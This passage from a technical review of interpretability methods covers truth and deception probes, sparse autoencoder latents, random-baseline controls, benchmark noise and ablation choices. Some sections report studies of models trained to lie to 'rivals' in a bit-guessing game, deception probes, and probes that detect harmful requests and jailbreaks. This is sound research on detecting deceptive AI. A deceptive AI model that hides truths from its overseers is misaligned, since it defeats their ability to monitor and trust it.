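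A jointly trained probe may succeed even if the model has no general notion of honesty. If the model represents factual truth along one direction and sycophancy along another, the sum of the two may detect both. Ying and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers. The joint probe was also trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, so it may miss a new kind.

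Even when a probe transfers well across domains, the model can also have narrow truth directions that work in only one. The researchers removed the general directions and those shared by several domains from the activations, then trained new probes on what was left. Most of the new probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the model contains general, partly shared and narrow truth directions.

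### Comparing two probe directions

Ying and colleagues also asked which pairs of probes transfer well. Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide. It was near zero for most pairs, including the definitional and empirical probes, even though the first scored 0.99 on the second's data. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

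where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot.

For example, take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Now suppose that the test activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation. The Mahalanobis cosine is then

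(100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09) ≈ 0.998

The probes differ only along a dimension in which the activations barely change, so they rank the examples almost identically. Real activations also vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively span fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between two probes predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. It predicts transfer well because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect on those data, so a probe that agrees with it must also do well. Because the measure requires a probe trained on the test domain, researchers can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one in a domain without labels.

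The similarity of two probes therefore depends on the text used to compare them. In the vision result, an average cosine of 0.08 between two vectors for the same concept doesn't by itself show that one would fail on the other's pictures. The neuron labels and the lists of concepts don't have this problem, because they don't depend on a cosine between probes.

### Labels that always agree

In the five truth datasets, true statements are also what the user expects, so a probe trained on them can't distinguish the two labels. Only the expectation-inverted dataset separates them. Jayabahu (2026) calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

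The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a "truth probe" trained on ally conversations is identical to a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on them. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so this probe's scores there must satisfy

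AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit could therefore still be read from the activations, although the first result alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth.

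The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may have detected a leftover copy of it. In another version, the model had to compare two quantities to work out the bit. A probe trained on both groups again reached 1.000, but only in later layers, and that model lied to rivals only part of the time.

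Aliasing doesn't determine which of the two labels a probe will follow. Two other trained models gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. The ally-trained probes for these models had equally ambiguous training labels, but they mostly tracked the truth, scoring 0.815 and 0.969.

Refitting can cause a related error when researchers compare conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe refitted on that wording's ally conversations scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe fitted on a reference wording and reused scored 0.986. Both scored perfectly on allies. A researcher who saw only the refitted probe's results would think the new wording had changed how the model represents the truth. Reusing one probe isn't always better, though. A probe fitted on the game with a stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model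 had to work the bit out, while refitted probes reached 1.000. It is safest to report results from both reused and refitted probes.

In the legal probe's examples, contracts are both legal and formal and recipes are neither, so the probe could be detecting either property. Adding more contracts and recipes won't show which. The examples also need informal legal text, such as a tenant's forum post about an eviction, and formal text that isn't legal, such as a journal article. If the probe still separates legal from non-legal text, formality can't be the explanation.

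### Probes on dictionary latents

A probe can take a few latents as input instead of the whole activation. If each latent stands for one concept, such a sparse probe should be less able to fit irrelevant details. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and public dictionaries. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. As baselines, they applied five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, to the full activations.

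With so many probes, some latent probe will beat the baselines on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data, then scored it on test data. They did this with the baselines alone and again with latent probes added. In the second run, a latent probe was the best method on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Latent probes also gave no overall advantage with very few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels. The researchers worked at the layer where the baselines did best, which may have favoured the baselines a little.

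Latent probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions on a single task, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on some datasets and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. A linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect even on the new datasets and jailbreaks. A single latent couldn't fit the training set. About 20 latents fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the new datasets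 and jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap, which fits the earlier finding that web text produced poor latents for refusal. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments don't test whether a dictionary breaks activations down well. Even a perfect dictionary with understandable latents might not yield probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thinks the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. A fairer test of interpretability would let people choose which latents a probe may use, based on what they understand about them.

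Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that probing was only one of several disappointments behind the decision. He also argued that a large gap on an important task counts against SAEs, whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or the dictionary failed to find it.

Marks's objection seems right about sparse probes, because a dictionary could represent the model's own concepts perfectly and still have no latent that matches a benchmark's definition of "harmful". The objection is weaker against DeepMind's finding that linear probes trained on the dictionary's reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents, also did significantly worse on the new data than probes on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore lost relevant information, whatever the right concepts are.

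### Which probe choices to vary

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training choices affect the scores of deception probes. Each probe learns to tell whether the model is processing a factual statement under an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. The shares were similar on Llama-3.3-70B. However, these shares depend on the range of options tested, and the Gemma sweep covered only three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model.

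For a claim based on a probe, the choices most worth varying are:

- **The concept labels.** Kantamneni and colleagues suspected errors in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of its labels. On those sentences, a single latent matched the vote much better than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. For legal language, two lawyers could label the passages independently, with a probe fitted to each set.
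- **The examples.** In a task on telling AI-written from human text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that scored 0.82 by responding to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Smith and colleagues found that only their harmless prompts contained questions. Both teams noticed these flaws by looking at latents, although Kantamneni and colleagues could also find theirs with an ordinary probe. Besides removing such cues, researchers can refit the probe on new samples and on other sources.
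- **The layer.** The ELMo result shows that the best layer can depend on the measure, so it helps to plot scores for all layers. If researchers pick one layer, they should do so on validation data.
- **The pooling of tokens.** On last-token activations, latent probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information across tokens. Both sides of a comparison need the same options.
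- **The regularisation**, which limits how large the probe's weights can become. In Llama models, Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transferred less well to sycophantic lying after chat training. In two Qwen models, they saw this only with much stronger regularisation than in their main experiments.
- **The number of latents.** More latents generally gave Kantamneni and colleagues better scores, but the DeepMind probes show that a set of latents can fit familiar data and still fail on new data. Testing 1, 5, 20 and 100 latents on both kinds of data would show whether latent 4,217 detects legal language alone or needs help from others.

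## What must a score be compared with before it counts as evidence?

A score needs to be compared with the score the same method gives when the claimed structure is missing, which is often well above the textbook chance level. It also needs to be compared with how much the score varies when only the seed changes, because a difference smaller than that variation may be luck. Random directions provided the first comparison for matched latents, and control labels provided it for probes. Whole dictionaries and the benchmarks that rank them need both comparisons.

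### The dead salmon problem

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotions, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model, a BERT with random weights. It averaged the model's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Although this network had learned nothing about sentiment, some of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% level, and a simple probe could predict this to some extent.

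Dictionaries are so large that it is easy to mistake chance results for real links. If you test 16,384 latents for a link to legal text at the 5% level, about 819 will pass even if none has one. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests solves this.

It may not solve the problem with the probe. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe may be able to tell whether a review contains "awful". Its accuracy could then be above 50% for a real reason, but one that has nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing the result with the same analysis of randomised systems. With B randomised runs, the p-value is

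p̂ = (1 + number of randomised runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised runs reaches the real score, p̂ is 1/21, or about 0.048. Each run has to repeat the whole analysis, including any search. If latent 4,217 was the best of 16,384 latents at detecting legal text, the fair comparison is between its score and the best latent's score in each randomised run.

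The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar". A result can beat every random network and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. This could happen if there is no single correct dictionary.

### Random models and half-random dictionaries

As a control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of transformers with random weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Automatic scoring rated the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A good description score therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. For example, a latent that is active on the word "plaintiff" is easy to describe, but it requires only that the network give different words different activations.

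The same control can work well for a different score, as it did when Gerasimov and colleagues counted recurring latents.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and stays fixed. Only the encoder learns.
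- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. On automatic descriptions, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. With a probe on a single latent, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the SAE scored 0.72. On RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others, the best baseline scored 0.73 and the SAE scored 0.72. For example, RAVEL might copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

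These headline numbers come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token, averaged over three seeds.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
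| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A latent that starts at right angles to a true feature can tilt towards it until their cosine is 0.6, which in 2,304 dimensions is about 29 standard deviations above chance. In a stricter version, each latent had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, which lowers the maximum to 0.31. The editing score was still 0.68, so the editing test seems to require very little alignment with any true direction.

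Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for single-latent probes and in 20 of 30 for editing. Where the difference wasn't significant, three seeds are too few to show that the scores are equal. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap between the probing scores of 0.72 and 0.69 is roughly −0.02 to 0.08.

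The editing test also had little room to show a difference in some settings. On Llama-3-8B, one kind of frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and its probes were exactly at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored only 0.527. A reader who assumed that a useless dictionary scores zero would badly misread both numbers.

The experiment still shows that a dictionary can do well on these tests with random or nearly random directions, so good scores are weak evidence that the directions are right. They could be right anyway, and the researchers describe their result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

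### Tests that ignore the directions

Some of these tests do not depend on the latents' decoder directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard public suite for comparing SAEs. One check shuffled the decoder of a public Gemma dictionary, so that each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction. The score for automatic descriptions stayed at 0.790, and the score for a probe on five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857. The fact-editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

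Descriptions and latent probes depend only on when a latent is active, so they can't support a claim about its direction. For these scores, the frozen encoder is the more informative baseline, because it makes the activity itself random. It also did noticeably worse on them, with only about 30% of its latents having description scores above 0.7.

Chanin also scored an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active latents as the trained one. It did worse on all six tests, but a probe on five of its latents was 74.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The random SAE therefore achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

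### High reconstruction without the true features

Artificial data allow the opposite check, because the structure is present and known. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. The best match by chance would have a cosine of about 0.4, according to the formula for random directions.

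When all the features were equally common, the Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 out of 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts.

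The features in this test occurred independently, which is unlikely for real concepts. However, Top-k also performed best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. The researchers suspect that its advantage doesn't carry over to language models, because half-random Top-k dictionaries also scored well on Gemma. That inference is weak, since their own results show that those scores don't indicate whether a dictionary has found the true features.

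### Where trained dictionaries clearly win

Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used a public SAE with 65,536 latents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to analyse descriptions of clinical trials. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in the eligibility rules of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen picked the best single latent on half of the trials and measured its F1 on the other half. F1 is high only if a latent is active on most of the relevant passages and rarely active elsewhere. The SAE had a latent with an F1 above 0.5 for 58 of the 167 attributes, compared with 19 for a random dictionary of the same size and 5 for individual coordinates of the activations.

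Shen also had one language model name the latents that a probe had chosen for predicting whether a trial would be completed. A second model then had to pick out the passages on which each latent was active, using only its name. The names passed this test for 46% of the SAE's latents and 20% of the random dictionary's. When the passages included weak activations, which made the test harder, the shares fell to 25% and 4%, so the SAE's relative advantage grew.

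At least two differences could explain why Shen's gap is so much larger than those in the frozen-baseline study. Shen's random dictionary had no training, whereas the frozen baselines could learn either when to activate their latents or which directions to use. Shen's measure, F1, also tends to be lower for rare concepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of passages mention pregnancy, and a latent is active on 70% of those and 20% of the rest. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of passage, it would be 75% accurate, but its F1 on the original passages would be only about 0.12. Shen's result comes from one SAE at one layer, so it doesn't show how often trained dictionaries outperform random ones by this much.

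For vision models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested which measures distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one and from random activations, and proposed two measures of their own. MATCHScore finds the latents whose activity best fits each human label, such as a striped belly in photographs of birds. TAPAScore uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checks whether the matched latents switch on or off as they should.

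MATCHScore dropped clearly for both random conditions, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. Three existing measures were worse at detecting the random conditions. One barely changed, another failed on the bird photographs but not on a second dataset, and a third gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. The first two were designed for single latents, so averaging them over a whole dictionary may be an unfair test.

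An untrained SAE also gets a higher MATCHScore as its dictionary grows, because there are more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score before they compare sizes. Even the corrected score is not enough evidence on its own. For Top-k SAEs on the bird photographs, it rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. The matched latents in larger dictionaries fit the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed.

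### What each control rules out

Beating a control rules out only explanations that would raise the control's score as well:

| Control | Explanation ruled out if the real score is clearly higher |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The search over many latents or the flexibility of the probe |
| Fully random dictionary | The number of latents, plus whatever random directions pick up from the activations |
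| Frozen decoder | A learned encoder that works with arbitrary directions |
| Frozen encoder | Learned directions that work with arbitrary activity |
| Shuffled decoder | The latents' activity alone, whatever their directions |
| Model with random weights | The text, the architecture and the SAE's training, without anything the model learned |
| Earlier checkpoint of the model | What the model had already learned by that point |

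A control can also be useless for a particular claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations among the options that need little compute. A rotation preserves everything a linear probe can read, so an ordinary linear probe trained on the rotated activations would score the same as one trained on the originals. The rotation is informative for claims about particular neurons, because it mixes them together.

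Computing time limits how many random baselines a study can run. Shuffling labels takes almost none, but Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, so 20 baselines would take 240 hours. With a single random run, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. A study that can run only one should report the gap between the real and random scores without calling it significant.

### Scoring the same dictionary again

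Many SAEBench tests involve random choices, such as which latents to describe, so the same dictionary can get different scores from run to run. To find out how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be before the gap is unlikely to be noise, Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma dictionary with 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation seed.

If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation s√2. Because s is itself an estimate from five runs, the 95% threshold uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, where t is 2.776. The minimum reliable difference is therefore

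|Δ|* = t · s · √2 ≈ 3.93 s

For a probe on a single latent, s was 0.009, so the threshold is 2.776 × 0.009 × 1.414, or about 0.035. Scores of 0.72 and 0.69 from one run each differ by 0.03, which is below the threshold, so they would not be evidence of a real difference.

| Test | Mean score | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact editing (RAVEL's combined score) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
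| Five-latent probe, 113 tasks | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Single-latent probe, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On the last test, two dictionaries would have to differ by almost as much as the whole score for the difference to count as evidence. The 113-task probe from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues is much more precise than the five-dataset probe, probably in part because it averages over so many tasks. For automatic descriptions, much of the noise came from the choice of latents. Scoring the same 1,000 latents each time halved s.

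Running each test S times per dictionary and averaging lowers the threshold to t · s · √(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3 s for three runs and 1.5 s for five. The audit's figures of 1.6 s and 1.0 s are too small for its own formula. The noise also varies by up to a factor of two between dictionaries, so it is safer to measure s on the dictionaries being compared.

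The threshold is meant for a single comparison. Ten equally good dictionaries form 45 pairs, and about two of those would differ by more than the threshold through noise alone, which is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon example.

### Two tests that failed

Low noise doesn't make a score valid, so Chanin also checked whether better dictionaries get better scores. Two of the six tests failed:

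- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe for one attribute, such as profession, trained on examples where it always goes together with another, such as gender. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks whether probes for other professions still work.

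When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean training makes a dictionary worse. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents.

Chanin checked TPP and SCR more directly, using artificial data with 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on it and ranked them by how closely their directions matched the true ones. At the standard setting, the rank correlation with this match was −0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR. But at that setting, a perfect dictionary made from the true directions had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so worse dictionaries tended to score higher. Chanin recommends against using either test.

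Latent probes did better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when the probe could use 16 latents. But on tasks that tested for a single known feature, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, even though the SAEs' average cosines with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Near the top of the scale, this score cannot distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one. The artificial check couldn't cover automatic descriptions or fact editing, which need real text and a real language model.

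### Training the dictionary again

The minimum reliable difference accounts for noise in the scoring. If two dictionaries' scores differ by more than that, the dictionaries probably do perform differently on the test. This doesn't show that one training method is better than the other, since training with another seed might reverse the order.

Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with three seeds each, and computed 34 scores for every run. Only seven differed reliably between the variants. Four were basic statistics such as reconstruction error. The others were the 113-task probe with one latent and with five, and the combined fact-editing score. For the single-latent probe on five datasets, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. The rest came from changes during training.

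On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came first with each seed. If the winner were chosen at random from four variants, three seeds would give three different winners with probability 3/4 × 2/4, or about 38%. As Chanin points out, we would expect this result from scores that carry no information about such small differences. The shares of variance are rough estimates because three seeds per variant is the minimum for this kind of analysis.

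The scores agreed better when the SAEs were very different. Across four SAEs of two architectures and two sparsity levels, the average rank correlation between scores was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants. SAEBench can therefore more easily support claims that one dictionary is much better than another than claims that a small change to the training recipe helped. Claims about small changes need several training runs of each recipe, with the spread between runs reported.

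Here are the two comparisons for latent 4,217, with invented numbers. The latent detects legal passages with an F1 of 0.62, and five rescorings on fresh samples give a standard deviation of 0.01, so the minimum reliable difference is about 0.04. The best latents from 20 untrained dictionaries all score below 0.35. But the best latent from a dictionary trained on a random-weight copy of the model scores 0.60, and that gap of 0.02 is too small to be reliable. Latent 4,217 therefore detects legal passages better than random directions do, but there is no good evidence that it depends on anything the model learned about law. It may respond mainly to legal vocabulary, and passages that discuss legal matters in everyday words would help to test that.

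## When a latent is switched off, what has been measured?

To show that latent 4,217 drives legal wording, a researcher has to intervene, usually by switching the latent off while the model runs. The size of the resulting change depends on the latent, but also on the value that replaces the latent's own, the measure of change, and the token at which the researcher measures. The dictionary usually determines the token, so results for a latent from two dictionaries can appear to conflict only because the measurements come from different places in the text.

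### The steps of a latent ablation

Suppose the model is reading a lease, and latent 4,217 has the value a on the word "tenant". Its direction in the dictionary is d. The researcher

1. runs the model up to layer 12 to get the activation h for "tenant",
2. computes a from h with the SAE's encoder,
3. subtracts the latent's contribution, h ← h − a·d,
4. runs the remaining layers, and
5. compares the next-token probabilities with those from an ordinary run.

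The usual comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the edit, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero if nothing changes, and it has no sign. Suppose that only "shall" and "will" could come next. If the ablation lowers the probability of "shall" from 60% to 40%, the KL divergence is 0.081. If it raises the probability from 40% to 60%, the result is also 0.081. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't show that latent 4,217 promotes legal words. In the experiments that Noël (2026) reports in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, 46% of measurements showed a rise in the probability of the token that the model had originally ranked first.

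Switching off a latent can also affect predictions beyond the next token. Noël measured the KL divergence again three tokens later and found it was 38% as large as at the edited token for latents at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but only 2% as large for latents at layer 24. A claim about legal wording concerns whole passages, so the researcher should also count legal terms in longer continuations.

Some researchers first replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, then set the latent to zero. The edit is still −a·d, but the baseline is a model that already runs on an imperfect copy of its activations. Some also remove the latent at every token instead of one. A paper needs to report both choices.

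### Zero, mean or another value

Subtracting a·d sets the latent to zero. More generally, the researcher can set it to any value r:

h ← h + (r − a)·d

| Replacement value r | Question that the result answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | What changes if the latent's contribution is missing? |
| The latent's average over some text | What changes if the latent no longer distinguishes this input from others? |
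| A value drawn from another input | What changes if the latent carries information about a different input? |

In the last option, called resampling, the researcher averages the effects of many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that this is quite different from inserting the average value once. If a latent is 0 on half the tokens and 10 on the rest, its average is 5, a value it never takes.

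*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation and resampling remove only information that varies across the chosen text. Suppose latent 4,217 averages 8 on contracts and 0.1 on web pages. In a contract, setting it to the contract average changes little, while setting it to the web page average almost switches it off. Researchers should therefore also report which text they used to compute the average.

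*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that zero has no special meaning for an attention head or a neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation for this reason. This objection to zero ablation is weaker for latents, which are zero on most tokens. But setting a latent to zero on "tenant" while related latents stay active could produce a combination that the model rarely encounters.

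In one case, described in a 2026 forum post, the choice changed the conclusion. The author trained a Top-k SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a latent that was active when a word or phrase repeated. To find which attention head drove it, the author ablated that layer's heads one at a time and measured the change in the latent's activity.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
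| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Head 3 seems to drive the latent under zero ablation, but under mean ablation the largest change comes from head 2 and goes in the opposite direction. The author doubts the zero-ablation result because no head output exactly zero during training. But the averages used for mean ablation came from the test prompts, which all contained a repetition, so they may have preserved part of the signal from head 3. Resampling from prompts without repetitions would help settle this. A second latent fell by about 30% under both methods when the author ablated head 6. The case covers one layer of one model.

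### Earlier evidence from activation patching

Researchers faced this problem before dictionaries became common. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studies a method that restores information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupts the prompt so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then copies one component's original activation into the corrupted run. If the model answers "Paris" again, the component probably matters.

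Researchers compared two ways to corrupt the prompt, adding random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" and replacing them with "Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in importance around layer 16, while replacement produced a barely visible peak, two to five times lower. In a second task, GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Different sets of attention heads appeared important under the two kinds of corruption, whichever measure the researchers used.

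Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts how the model normally works. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one.

The choice of measure also mattered, because probability can fail to reveal heads that work against the right answer. After replacement, the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, and since probability can't fall below zero, restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected, so one known harmful head, which lowered it by 0.022, was missed. The difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, has no such limit and did reveal the head. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement and logit differences. The same limit can hide the effect of removing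 a latent. If legal words are already very unlikely, removing latent 4,217 can hardly lower their probability, even if the latent normally promotes them.

### The dictionary determines where the measurement happens

A latent is active on many tokens, and researchers usually measure its effect at the token where it is most active. That token depends on the SAE's encoder, so it may differ between dictionaries. For example, removing latent 4,217 might have an effect of 0.2 at "tenant" and 0.8 at "plaintiff". If the latent peaks on "tenant" and its counterpart in another dictionary peaks on "plaintiff", researchers will report 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The two latents will appear to have different effects, although their effects might be identical at each word.

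Noël tested how often this happens with six Top-k SAEs for each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. All six had the same starting weights and trained on 12 million tokens. One used ordinary settings, and each of the others changed one thing:

- a learning rate ten times lower
- 41 active latents per token instead of 82
- a different order of the training text
- a soft-frozen decoder, as in Korznikov and colleagues' baseline, with a limit of 0.80
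- a soft-frozen decoder with a limit of 0.90

The shared starting weights were meant to make latent number i comparable across the six dictionaries.

On 384 sequences of 512 tokens, two dictionaries had the same top token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. In Gemma-2-2B, choosing at random among the tokens where each latent is active would give 3.5% agreement. Increasing the evaluation text from 96 to 1,536 sequences lowered agreement from 18.1% to 10.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 13.6% to 9.4% in Gemma-3-1B, because it added candidate tokens.

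### Separating the token from the dictionary

Noël tested how much the choice of token matters by measuring each latent's effect at six tokens in each dictionary and splitting the variance of the effects into parts. One part, the latent-by-dictionary variance, is large if a latent matters more in one dictionary than in another, beyond any difference that affects all latents alike. When each dictionary has its own tokens, this part mixes real disagreement between dictionaries with differences between tokens. So Noël also measured the effects in all six dictionaries at the same tokens, choosing those where the latent was clearly active in every dictionary.

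| Model | Tokens | Latent-by-dictionary share of variance | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Each dictionary's own | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Each dictionary's own | 11.9% | 0.634 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Shared | 2.4% | 0.767 |

Both rows for each model use the same latents, 93 in Gemma-2-2B and 53 in Gemma-3-1B. The 0.0% means the estimate was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries therefore came from the tokens.

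The last column estimates how well the ranking of latents would hold up with another dictionary, where 1 is perfect. It is the generalizability coefficient,

Eρ² = v_a / (v_a + v_ab + v_e / n)

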